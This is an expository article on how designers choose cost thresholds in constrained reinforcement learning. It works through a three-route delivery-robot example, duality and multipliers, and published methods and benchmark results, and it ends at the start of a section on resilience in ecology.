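# Choosing constraint thresholds in constrained reinforcement learning

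## Constrained reinforcement learning and what a threshold does

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make decisions in sequence. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records whatever the designer wants to limit, such as collisions or energy drawn from a battery. The algorithm still maximises reward, but only among behaviours whose expected total cost stays at or below a fixed amount, called the threshold or limit.

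Most algorithms take the threshold as given. Choosing it is hard because the designer usually has to set it before knowing how much reward the agent will lose for each unit of safety gained, or whether any policy can meet the limit.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It extends an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. At every step the agent receives a reward r and, in the constrained version, a cost c. The agent's policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state, so it may be random.

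A sum over endless steps may not be finite, so the model usually shrinks later terms by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The two quantities that matter are the expected discounted totals

R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over all the chance in the policy and the environment. The problem is then to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d,

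where d is the threshold. With several kinds of cost there is one such condition for each, with thresholds d₁, d₂ and so on.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in this form for robots that must stay safe while they learn, but sums rewards and costs over a fixed number of steps without discounting. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) instead requires a "utility" to be at least b. The two forms are equivalent because a cost is a negative utility, so "cost at most d" means "utility at least −d". Both papers define the threshold as part of the problem, alongside the states and actions, as if it came with the environment.

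A threshold copied to a setting with a different discount factor γ becomes a different requirement. Suppose the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.99, an agent that causes an event at every step accumulates a total discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a limit of 5 allows an event at roughly one step in twenty. Early events count for more, since an event at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the total. With γ at 0.9, the same limit would allow an event at roughly every second step.

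A threshold is feasible if at least one policy meets it. A set of thresholds is feasible if at least one policy meets all of them. For example, a robot can watch one room for 60 per cent of its time, or a second room for 60 per cent, but it cannot do both.

### A delivery robot with three routes

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand. A delivery robot chooses one of three routes on each trip. Route A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, route B has a reward of 8 and a cost of 3, and route C has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. These values are fixed, and there is no discounting. The robot may randomise, taking one route on some share of its trips and another on the rest.

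Every route has a cost of at least 1, so any mixture of routes has an average cost of at least 1, and no policy can meet a limit d below 1. When d = 1, the robot can only take route C, which gives a reward of 2.

When the threshold d is between 1 and 3, the agent can mix B and C. If it takes B with probability p and C otherwise, its expected cost is 1 + 2p and its expected reward is 2 + 6p. Setting the expected cost equal to d gives p = (d − 1)/2 and an expected reward of 3d − 1, so each extra unit of permitted cost adds 3 units of reward. Mixing C with A would be worse because it adds 8 units of reward for 7 of cost, or about 1.14 per unit.

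At d = 3, the robot always takes route B and earns 8. With a higher limit, it can earn more only by sometimes taking route A instead, which adds 2 units of reward and 5 units of cost each time. The best reward is therefore 8 + 0.4(d − 3) for d between 3 and 8. At d = 8, the robot always takes A and earns 10, so raising the limit further has no effect.

Write V\*(d) for the best expected reward attainable at threshold d. The curve it traces is the reward–cost frontier:

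| Limit d | Best policy | V\*(d) | Trips that cost more than d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none exists | – | – |
| 1 | always C | 2 | none |
| 2 | half B, half C | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | always B | 8 | none |
| 5 | three-fifths B, two-fifths A | 8.8 | 40% |
| 8 | always A | 10 | none |
| 10 | always A | 10 | none |

*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if a problem with M constraints has a feasible policy, it also has an optimal one that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. The robot has one constraint, so it needs to randomize between at most two routes.

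### A limit on the average

The last column of the table may be surprising, but C(π) is an average, so a policy can respect the limit and still exceed it on half of its runs. Vignola and colleagues state that their constraint does not guarantee anything about each individual trajectory. They add that computing the expected cost exactly would require averaging infinitely many runs, so in their experiments they estimate it from a finite number of separate evaluation runs. Whether a trained policy meets its threshold must therefore be judged statistically from that estimate.

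*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls such a constraint soft. The agent may visit situations whose cost is far above the threshold if it does so rarely enough. The constraint becomes hard when the threshold equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have. For the robot, this happens at d = 1, because the average cost can be 1 only if every trip costs 1.

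Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, set a stricter requirement, that total damage stay within a budget on every trajectory with probability one. In their example, an agent can go left, which brings both reward and a unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. With a budget of Δ units, the best plan is to go left exactly Δ times and then right. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, so they add the remaining budget to the state. For the delivery robot, an every-trip limit of 2 would leave only route C and a reward of 2, where the average limit allows 5. At a limit of 5 the gap is much smaller, 8 against 8.8. The reward lost to the stronger guarantee therefore also depends on the threshold.

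In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations, including limits at each step and a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. They attribute the popularity of constraining the average to its similarity to the reward objective. The constrained average and the reward objective are both expected sums, so if they share a discount factor, a weighted combination of the two is also an expected sum, and methods built for ordinary reinforcement learning apply to it directly.

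A limit on average cost can also bound the probability of entering an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues set out an inequality that control researchers have used for this purpose: the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is never larger than the expected number of visits. If the cost counts visits without a discount, a limit of 0.05 ensures that at most 5 per cent of runs enter an unsafe state. However, the limit can be stricter than the designer intended. If a run that goes wrong typically spends ten steps in the unsafe region, the same limit allows only about 0.5 per cent of runs to go wrong, which is ten times stricter than intended, and the agent earns less reward as a result.

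### Why the frontier rises and flattens

The robot's frontier rises steeply at first, then more gently, and then levels off. The numbers in that example are invented, but in any CMDP, V\*(d) never decreases as d grows, and it is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes above it.

Any policy with an expected cost of at most 2 also has an expected cost of at most 3, so loosening the limit only adds policies to choose from.

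V\*(d) is also concave in the limit d. If π₁ and π₂ are the best policies at two feasible limits, d₁ and d₂, a combined policy can choose between them at random before the run starts, following π₁ throughout with probability μ and π₂ throughout otherwise. Its expected cost is at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂, and its expected reward is μV\*(d₁) + (1 − μ)V\*(d₂). The best policy at the limit μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂ must have at least that expected reward, which is the definition of concavity.

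That argument has a gap. Tossing a coin at the start is not a policy in the sense above, because the agent must remember the result. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) close this gap with occupation measures. A policy's occupation measure is the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state-action pair. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these shares. The set of shares that policies can produce is convex, so some third policy produces any weighted average of two policies' shares. That third policy matches the coin toss in both reward and cost without remembering anything. Ding and colleagues prove both properties in the same way for problems with finitely many states and actions.

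If the robot had to commit to a single route instead of randomizing between routes, its best reward would be 2 for every limit from 1 to just under 3, then jump to 8 at a limit of 3 and to 10 at a limit of 8. A tiny change in the threshold could therefore change the reward a lot or not at all.

The proof also considers all possible policies, while a practical system searches only those its neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can come within ε of any policy in every state, the occupation measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound is reassuring for moderate discounts, but at γ = 0.99 the error could reach 100ε, so for long-horizon tasks the smooth concave frontier is better treated as an approximation whose quality depends on the network.

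### The multiplier as a slope

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the constraint into a charge. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a non-negative price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ there is no constraint left and the agent simply maximises reward minus λ times cost. Route A then scores 10 − 8λ, B scores 8 − 3λ and C scores 2 − λ. When λ is below 0.4 route A wins, between 0.4 and 3 route B wins, and above 3 route C wins.

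The multiplier λ that corresponds to a given limit d is the one that minimizes the dual function, which is the highest value of the Lagrangian at each λ. For d = 2, the dual function is the largest of 10 − 6λ, 8 − λ and 2 + λ. It is never below V\*(2), because a policy that meets the limit has C(π) − d at or below zero, so the penalty term does not reduce its value. The dual function therefore gives an upper bound, which is 7 at λ = 1 and 6 at λ = 4. The lowest bound is 5, at λ = 3, and it equals V\*(2).

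Paternain and colleagues prove that the lowest bound equals the true optimum for all CMDPs with bounded rewards, provided that some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). This was not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. The result also supports the many primal-dual algorithms, which alternate between training the policy and adjusting λ.

The resulting multiplier, 3, is also the slope of the frontier at d = 2. In general, the optimal multiplier equals the reward gained per unit of loosening. For the robot, it is 3 for limits between 1 and 3, 0.4 between 3 and 8, and 0 above 8, where the limit has no effect. Economists call this multiplier a shadow price. The frontier has no single slope at a corner, and Ding and colleagues state the correspondence in terms of subgradients, the slopes of all the lines that touch the curve there without cutting through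 it. At d = 3, loosening the limit gains 0.4 reward per unit and tightening it loses 3, so every λ from 0.4 to 3 qualifies.

A designer can skip the threshold and set λ directly by adding a weighted penalty to the reward, as many have done, but this makes it hard to obtain a particular cost. In the robot example, every λ between 0.4 and 3 produces route B, with a cost of 3. Lowering λ from 0.41 to 0.39 raises the cost to 8. No λ singles out a cost of 2, because at exactly λ = 3 all mixtures of B and C score the same, and the average cost could be anywhere from 1 to 3. Paternain and colleagues observe that weights and thresholds trace out the same set of trade-offs, but that the relation between them "is not trivial" and tuning weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. In their view, writing down a limit is often considerably simpler. That seems right, since a limit is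 at least in the units of the harm. A designer can say what five collisions per thousand trips would mean, though she may still not know whether five is the right number.

### What the designer does not know

Someone who could see the robot's whole frontier should choose a limit of 3, unless she values saving a unit of cost at more than 3 units of reward or less than 0.4. Without seeing the frontier, she has no reason to prefer 3 to 2 or 5. Compared with a limit of 3, a limit of 2 gives up 3 units of reward to save one unit of cost, and a limit of 5 adds two units of cost for 0.8 units of reward. No policy can meet a limit of 0.5.

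The central difficulty in choosing a threshold d is that the designer must set it before she can solve the problem, but she learns the trade-off she would want to consult only from the solution. That trade-off is the slope of the frontier, the rate at which the best achievable return changes with d.

Solving the problem at one threshold gives only an upper bound on the reward at others. It doesn't show where the frontier's slope changes abruptly or where the problem becomes infeasible. The bound holds because the frontier is concave, so it never rises above its tangent at the solved point: V\*(d′) ≤ V\*(d) + λ(d′ − d). Suppose training the robot at a limit of 2 gives a reward of 5 and a multiplier of 3. At a limit of 5, the bound is 14 but the true optimum is 8.8. At a limit of 8, the bound is 23 but the true optimum is 10. At a limit of 0.5, the bound is 0.5, although no policy can meet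 that limit.

A designer could train at many limits and plot the curve. This may be practical for one cost, but three costs with ten candidate limits each require a thousand training runs, and each point is an estimate from a finite sample. Designers therefore tend to start from what Ding and colleagues call a nominal specification, a first guess whose feasibility is unknown and which may be too strict or too loose.

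Ding and colleagues, who propose searching for the policy and the limits together, describe two situations in which the thresholds are unknown at the outset. In the first, m users draw on a common budget B. Each user has a reward and a cost (consumption of the shared resource), and the system must set a limit for each user i that maximizes the average reward while keeping the sum of the limits at or below B. Only the total is given in advance, and good individual limits depend on the slope of every user's frontier. Suppose the delivery robot shares a budget of 10 with a second robot that gains 1 unit of reward per unit of cost over the relevant range. An even split gives each of them 5. Moving 2 units from the first robot to the second loses 0.8 and gains 2. Moving a third unit would lose 3 and gain 1, so the best split is 3 and 7, and finding it requires knowing both curves. Ding and colleagues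 note that the total may also be uncertain.

Their second case comes from preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from people's judgements of its behaviour. Several rewards each represent a human preference, and another, "intrinsic" reward measures uncertainty arising from disagreement among the people. To encourage exploration, the agent maximises the intrinsic reward while keeping each preference reward above its own threshold. The thresholds limit how much the agent may sacrifice each preference for exploration. No physical quantity determines these thresholds in the way that a battery's capacity might determine an energy limit, and because people's preferences vary, the designer does not know the thresholds before training.

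## Thresholds fixed by the designer, 1991 to the present

In 1991 Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz analysed how the optimal value and optimal policy of a CMDP change when the problem's parameters change. In 1993 Altman and Vladimir Gaitsgory examined whether solutions stay stable under small perturbations. Altman's 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, became the standard reference for the model. In this work the designer supplies the threshold d as part of the problem. She can then use a sensitivity analysis to learn what she would gain by loosening d slightly.

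When a problem has only a handful of states, the designer can easily try different values of the limit d. She can solve the problem exactly at one value, check how the optimal return changes with d, and solve it again at another. Once neural networks replaced tables, each solution took a training run of many thousands or millions of steps. Researchers continued to treat d as given, but trying a new value now required another such run.

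### Adjusting the multiplier

Most of the newer methods leave d alone and search for the multiplier. After each round of training, a primal-dual method estimates the policy's expected cost and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. While the cost exceeds the limit, λ rises. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never under zero. Between these updates the agent trains like any other reinforcement learning agent, with a reward of r − λc at each step. The limit appears only in the update of λ, so it affects the policy only through the price of cost.

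*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) built this update into an algorithm for neural networks, usually called RCPO. It runs three learning processes at different speeds. The fastest estimates the long-run value of the penalised reward, a slower one improves the policy, and the slowest adjusts λ, so the policy has nearly adapted to each value of λ before λ changes. The policy trains on the discounted cost, but the update to λ uses the constraint itself, which need not be a discounted sum. A designer can therefore limit, for example, the average torque over a run or the probability of a crash.

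Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy that meets the limit d, provided that every local minimum of the cost, where no small change to the policy can lower it, is within d. For the delivery robot, whose lowest-cost route has a cost of 1, this assumption holds for limits of 1 or more and fails for lower limits. The proof thus assumes that the designer chose a limit the agent can meet, which may be what she is least sure of.

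Their main experiments used six simulated robots. They limited average torque to 25 per cent to prolong the life of the motors, and compared RCPO with agents trained on a fixed penalty weight. Each cell below gives the final torque and the reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
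| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

The middle column is good evidence against choosing weights by hand. With the same weight, the Swimmer ended above the limit and the HalfCheetah earned no reward. RCPO ended near 25 per cent on five of the six robots, although slightly above it on three of those.

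In the table, limiting torque to about 25 per cent reduced the HalfCheetah's reward by roughly half and the Humanoid's by almost nothing. The limit should have had no effect on the Walker2d, because the agent with no penalty already used 24.6 per cent. An exact solver would have returned λ = 0 there. RCPO instead finished with less than a fifth of the unpenalised reward, so training with a limit can reduce reward even when the unpenalised agent already meets that limit.

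### Bounding the reward instead

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, swapped the roles of reward and cost, so that their agent minimises cost while keeping expected reward above a lower bound. They wanted to avoid "bang-bang" control, in which a robot's commands jump rapidly between extremes. Such commands can maximise reward in simulation, but they waste energy and wear out real machines. A designer in this situation often knows what counts as doing the task but has little idea how much effort it requires.

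They tested the method on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a humanoid stand, and making it walk. They required an average reward of at least 0.9 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the constrained agent with one trained on reward alone and one trained on the benchmark's original reward, which includes a bonus for gentle control. The constrained agent had the lowest average control penalty on all three tasks.

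On the delivery robot's frontier, this means choosing a reward and reading off the corresponding cost limit. Requiring a reward of at least 5 gives the same policy as limiting cost to 2. The reward bound is easier to state when the designer knows the best attainable reward, here 10. But the percentage of that reward she asks for doesn't tell her the cost. At 80 per cent, the lowest-cost policy is route B, with a cost of 3, while at 90 per cent the cost nearly doubles to 5.5. A reward bound can also be infeasible, since no mixture of routes earns 11.

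The multiplier in this version is a weight on reward. Early in training, an agent that has not yet learned the task is far below the bound, so the weight keeps growing. Bohez and colleagues observe that it can become large enough to make learning unstable. They therefore divide the whole objective by one plus the weight. The agent then maximises a weighted average of the two terms, which stays bounded however large the weight becomes. They also cap the weight.

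They extended the method so that the bound applies in every state, with a neural network producing a separate multiplier for each. This suits a walking robot that should hold a steady speed, because a bound on its average speed would permit lurching. However, they point out that a fixed bound may be impossible to meet in some states. For example, a pendulum that is still swinging up cannot yet earn the reward for standing upright, so it may miss a bound that is reasonable for the task as a whole.

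RCPO and value-constrained control both find the weight automatically but leave the limit to the designer. Bohez and colleagues also trained a single policy that accepts a range of limits as input, but someone still has to choose which limit to use.

### The scalarization fallacy

These methods find the right weight, λ, but using it to fold the cost into the reward and then running an ordinary algorithm is not enough to solve the problem. The belief that it is enough is called the scalarization fallacy. Scalarization means combining several objectives into one number.

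In the delivery robot example, the right weight for a limit of 2 is 3. At that weight, routes B and C and every mixture of them have the same penalised reward. An agent that maximises the penalised reward may therefore always take B, which breaks the limit, or always take C, which earns 2 when 5 is possible within the limit. The half-and-half mixture also maximises the penalised reward, but it scores no higher than the others.

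The primal-dual update has the same problem. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 0.4, and the robot takes the best route for each value of λ. It first takes A, whose cost exceeds the limit by 6, so λ rises to 2.4. It then takes B, which exceeds the limit by 1, and λ rises to 2.8 and then to 3.2. At 3.2 it takes C, which is 1 below the limit, and λ falls back to 2.8. The robot then alternates between B and C for the rest of training. A smaller step size narrows the swings in λ but not the swings in cost, because the robot still takes B when λ is just below 3 and C when it is just above. If the policy also changes gradually, the share of B trips rises whenever λ is below 3 and falls whenever it is above, so the policy and λ circle around the solution.

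Over many updates, the robot takes each route half the time, for an average cost of 2 and an average reward of 5. The policies therefore solve the problem on average, although no single policy does. A designer who saves only the last policy gets either a cost of 3 or a reward of 2, depending on when she stops. She could instead keep policies from both halves of the cycle and pick one at random before each run. Other researchers have changed the algorithm to reduce the oscillations. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) mentions, for example, a 2020 method that adds correction terms to the multiplier update and a 2023 method that adds a quadratic term to the Lagrangian.

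The problem arises only at some limits. At d = 3, the same procedure moves λ from 0 to 2 in one step, the robot takes route B at a cost of exactly 3, and the updates stop. A weight can easily hit a limit only if the limit is at a corner of the frontier. In a task with very many policies, the corners may be so close together that the jumps hardly matter.

### Limits that no policy can meet

If the robot's limit is instead 0.5, every update raises λ, because every route has a cost of at least 1. With the same step size, the first update takes λ to 3. Above that value the robot always chooses C, whose cost exceeds the limit by 0.5, so λ rises by 0.2 with each update and is around 200 after a thousand. At a feasible limit, the dual function never falls below the best attainable reward. Here, with the robot choosing C, it is 2 − 0.5λ, which decreases without bound as λ grows.

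The robot ends up on route C. Compared with route B, its reward falls from 8 to 2 and its cost from 3 to 1, which is still above the limit of 0.5. The designer might well have preferred B had she known that 0.5 was out of reach, but the update cannot take this into account. It keeps raising the penalty as long as the cost exceeds the limit, even if only by a little.

In this example, the growth of λ does no further harm because C is the best route whenever λ is above 3. It would do harm if the costs were estimated. When λ is 200, an error of 0.01 in the estimated cost shifts the penalised score by 2, which equals route C's entire reward. Reward then has almost no influence on what the agent learns.

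One defence is to cap the multiplier λ, as RCPO does. Tessler and colleagues note that the cap can be infinite when their assumption about feasible minima holds. When the assumption fails, λ rises to the cap and stays there. The cap was meant as a safeguard, but the designer who chose it has in effect chosen a fixed penalty weight when she meant to set a limit. For the robot at a limit of 0.5, a cap of 2 results in route B and a cap of 5 in route C.

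A growing multiplier does not prove that a limit is infeasible. In the experiments of Bohez and colleagues, the multiplier grew because the agent had not yet learned the task. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) observe in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* that in several earlier studies the algorithm never met its limit on some tasks, and that approximation errors, noise or an infeasible constraint could each be the reason.

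Calian and colleagues aim to handle wrongly set limits directly. They describe a product manager who wants to improve one metric without letting another drop by more than "approximately X%", where X is often inaccurate and may not be achievable. Breaking such a limit is undesirable but not catastrophic. They want an algorithm that meets the limit when it can and otherwise finds a reasonable compromise.

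Their method, MetaL, keeps the primal-dual update but makes its step size adjustable. The step size is a constant times eᵃ, and the algorithm tunes a during training. In each round, MetaL updates λ, updates the networks on part of a batch, and then measures how accurately the updated value network predicts penalised returns on the rest of the batch. It changes a in the direction that would have reduced that prediction error. The term "meta-gradient" refers to this last step, in which the algorithm differentiates through its own update.

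The parameter *a* behaves differently under feasible and infeasible limits. On a cart-pole task with a feasible limit, *a* rose at first, while violations were frequent, and the multiplier λ moved quickly. Once the cost was close to the limit, the effective step shrank and λ settled. Changing the environment so that more violations occurred made the same limit infeasible. The cost then stayed well above the limit and *a* fell. Because the step depends exponentially on *a*, it soon dropped to nearly zero. λ stopped growing, and the agent maximised reward with λ almost constant for the rest of training.

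They ran all the methods on four simulated robots with several limits and difficulty settings, some feasible and some not. The table gives averages over all the runs. Overshoot is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not. The highest possible return is 1,000.

| Method | Return | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 927.66 | 0.49 |
| MetaL | 921.16 | 0.24 |
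| RCPO-style multiplier | 648.42 | 0.17 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 906.76 | 0.27 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 684.30 | 0.17 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 385.42 | 0.18 |
| Fixed weight of 100 | 314.93 | 0.20 |

The last three rows show real learning problems that resemble the robot's at d = 0.5. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 lowered the return by more than half but did not reduce the overshoot. The ordinary multiplier update reached the same overshoot of 0.17, and its return collapsed where the limit was infeasible. MetaL's overshoot was half that of the unconstrained agent, and its return was less than 1 per cent lower.

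Whether MetaL's compromise is better depends on how bad a violation is. Calian and colleagues ranked the methods by return minus 1,000 times the overshoot, on which MetaL scores 677.93 and the ordinary multiplier 478.60. They picked a weight of 1,000 so that full return and a full unit of overshoot would count equally. The ordinary multiplier would score higher if the weight were above about 3,700. The weight was used only in the evaluation and is not part of MetaL. MetaL's multiplier stops changing when its step size vanishes, which depends on the accuracy of a value network and not on how bad a violation is. The designer of the delivery robot could not choose whether the multiplier froze at 2, which would give route B, or at 4, which would give route C.

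A fixed weight of 0.1 did nearly as well as MetaL on average, but it failed completely on the humanoid at the most lenient setting, where the limit was feasible. The case for MetaL is therefore that it needs no weight chosen in advance and handles both feasible and infeasible limits. MetaL matched the ordinary multiplier when the limit was feasible.

### How benchmarks set their limits

Researchers who compare algorithms also have to set limits. Much of this work uses Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In a typical 1,000-step episode, each step spent over a speed limit or each collision adds 1 to the cost. Wagner and colleagues give 25 as an example of a commonly used limit. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, instead scale the limit with the difficulty of the task, which they describe as standard practice.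 They set it at 5 for three tasks in which a robot runs under a speed limit, 20 for reaching a goal among obstacles (Goal), 35 for also pushing a box (Push), and 40 for pressing the right button among moving obstacles (Button).

They varied the limit by task because they would learn little from a single one. A loose limit would hardly constrain the easy tasks, and a tight one would make the hard tasks infeasible. To check this, they ran every method again with a limit of 20 on all six tasks. Their main subject is inferring constraints from people's preferences, but one comparison method is an ordinary primal-dual algorithm that receives the true cost, so its results isolate the effect of the limit.

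| Task | Scaled limit | Return | Return at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2619 | 2803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3057 | 3075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5876 | 6248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

On the running tasks, quadrupling the permitted violations raised the return by 7 per cent at most. Tightening the limit cut the return by 62 per cent on Push and 71 per cent on Button. Li and colleagues describe these returns as near zero for all methods, which left them unable to tell good algorithms from bad.

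The limit of 20 was not infeasible on those tasks, though. The algorithm finished with an average cost of 19.82 on Push and 18.50 on Button, inside the limit in both cases. What the test found was a steep stretch of the frontier. Over this range, each unit of permitted cost is worth about 0.18 units of return on Push and 0.32 on Button. On Walker2d, where returns run into the thousands, a unit of permitted cost is worth little more than 1. (These are returns of trained agents rather than true optima, and the uniform-limit results come without error bars, so the slopes are rough.)

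The same limit can thus be generous, harmless or too strict for useful behaviour, depending on the task. Scaling the limits is sensible for a benchmark, but researchers could do it only because they had already trained many agents on these tasks and knew roughly which costs allow useful behaviour. They picked limits, such as 40 collisions per episode for pressing buttons and 20 for walking to a goal, to make comparisons informative, not to define how many collisions are acceptable. A designer with a new task has no previous runs to consult and cannot choose a limit just because it produces interesting results.

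### The argument for zero

Wagner and colleagues conclude from the same kind of variation that nobody should choose positive limits where safety is critical. They report that the amount of violation an agent needs to make progress in learning is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 on a pushing task and well below 1 on speed-limit tasks, and that it also varies with the algorithm and the network. They argue that if the workable limit depends on such things, it is a tuning parameter that has been mistaken for part of the problem statement, and that it also encodes an arbitrary notion of "acceptable risk". When a cost stands for a collision with a person, no number of collisions is acceptable, so the limit should be zero.

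Setting the threshold at zero has three advantages. Because a run's cost cannot be negative, a zero limit on the average cost also holds on each run. A zero limit also means the same thing at every discount factor, and rescaling the cost does not change it.

A threshold of zero causes problems for the primal-dual update, however. When d is 0, the difference C(π) − d can never be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, just as it does at an infeasible limit. Wagner and colleagues report that the outcome then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. If it is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent becomes permanently overcautious. Paternain and colleagues' proof that the multiplier method has zero duality gap also does not cover this case, because it requires a policy strictly within the limit and no policy has a cost below zero.

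Methods without a multiplier have a different weakness. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, makes small updates and tries to stay within the limit at each one. If no nearby policy meets the limit, it ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. Wagner and colleagues give a two-step example. In the first state, one action leads to a second state, where the agent can either act safely and collect a reward or act unsafely and incur a cost. The best policy goes to the second state and acts safely there. While CPO is still learning to act safely, it also lowers the cost by visiting the second state less often, and it never reverses this change. An agent that starts by going there half the time can never earn more than half of the best reward.

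Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires less at each update. It finds the lowest cost that a small change to the policy could reach, requires a fixed fraction of the reduction from the current cost to that level, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. If the current cost is 3 and the best nearby policy has a cost of 2.6, a fraction of 0.75 requires the next policy to cost at most 2.7. A policy that meets this requirement always exists, so the algorithm needs no separate mode for getting back within the limit.

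Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, setting the limit to zero for every algorithm that takes one. The main measures were the share of episodes without any violation and the "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. SB-TRPO completed at least 98 per cent of episodes without a violation on the two speed-limit tasks and on a task that involves driving in circles. The share was 79 and 71 per cent on the two pushing tasks, and 68 and 66 per cent on the two goal-reaching tasks, with an average cost of 18 on the latter. CPO had fewer violations on the goal-reaching tasks, but its reward there was negative. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

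Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the other algorithms with a limit of 15 to show what positive limits do. On a swimming task, the share of CPO's episodes without a violation fell from 99 per cent to almost zero. An agent allowed 15 steps over the speed limit evidently uses that allowance in nearly every episode. They conclude that on the easier tasks the looser limit reduced safety without substantially improving reward. That is right for the swimming task but not for driving in circles, where CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and that of C-TRPO, a related method, rose from 0.54 to 11, even with every unsafe episode counted as zero. With a limit of zero, those two algorithms had produced agents that were safe mainly because they did very little. SB-TRPO's safe reward of 7.5, with 99 per cent of episodes free of violations, is stronger evidence for aiming at zero. It shows that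 a better algorithm can recover much of that reward without loosening the limit.

Dropping the threshold does not remove all the tuning. When Wagner and colleagues varied the required fraction of cost reduction between 0.6 and 0.9, higher values made agents safer but reduced their reward, in a nearly linear trade-off. In theory, any fraction below 1 leads to the same final policy, but in finite training the fraction partly determines the balance between safety and reward, as a threshold did. Still, 0.75 did well on all seven tasks, which no single positive limit is likely to do.

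### Tasks with no zero-cost policy

The argument for a threshold of zero is weakest when no policy can achieve zero cost, as with the delivery robot, whose lowest-cost route has a cost of 1. Wagner and colleagues address this case for problems with finitely many states and actions. They prove that the idealised form of SB-TRPO converges to the lowest achievable cost, whether or not that is zero, and to the highest reward among the policies that achieve it. Under this method, the robot would always take route C.

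A limit of zero therefore becomes an instruction to reduce cost as far as possible and consider reward only to break ties. This gives cost infinite weight relative to reward. If the robot had a fourth route, D, with a cost of 0.99 and no reward, the rule would choose D over C, giving up all the robot's reward to reduce cost by 0.01. Someone who objects to a limit of 3 as arbitrary should find this rule at least as hard to justify.

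A threshold of zero is not sensible for some costs, such as the energy a robot uses when it moves. Wagner and colleagues accept positive thresholds for resource use and for wear and tear, and reserve zero for catastrophic events.

A threshold of zero can be unattainable when the environment is random. In one of the RCPO experiments, Tessler and colleagues trained a simulated Mars rover to cross a rocky grid, with the probability of a crash limited to 0.01 or 0.5. The rover sometimes moves in a random direction, a crash ends the mission, and shorter paths pass more rocks. If every path to the goal passes within one random step of a rock, the rover can eliminate the risk of a crash only by not making the trip. A mission planner who sends it anyway accepts some probability of losing it, and setting the threshold to zero would not save her from having to decide how much. She may find it hard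 to choose between 1 and 5 per cent, and either choice will be somewhat arbitrary.

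## Relaxing requirements at a stated price, 2020 to 2023

MetaL lets an agent violate a limit it cannot meet, but the designer cannot control by how much. In 2020 a group of control researchers at the University of Pennsylvania proposed a method that gives her that control. She specifies both a requirement and a penalty for violating it by any given amount, and the optimiser relaxes the requirement until the added penalty would exceed the gain from relaxing it further. They call the resulting behaviour resilient, a term they borrowed from ecology.

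### Resilience in ecology

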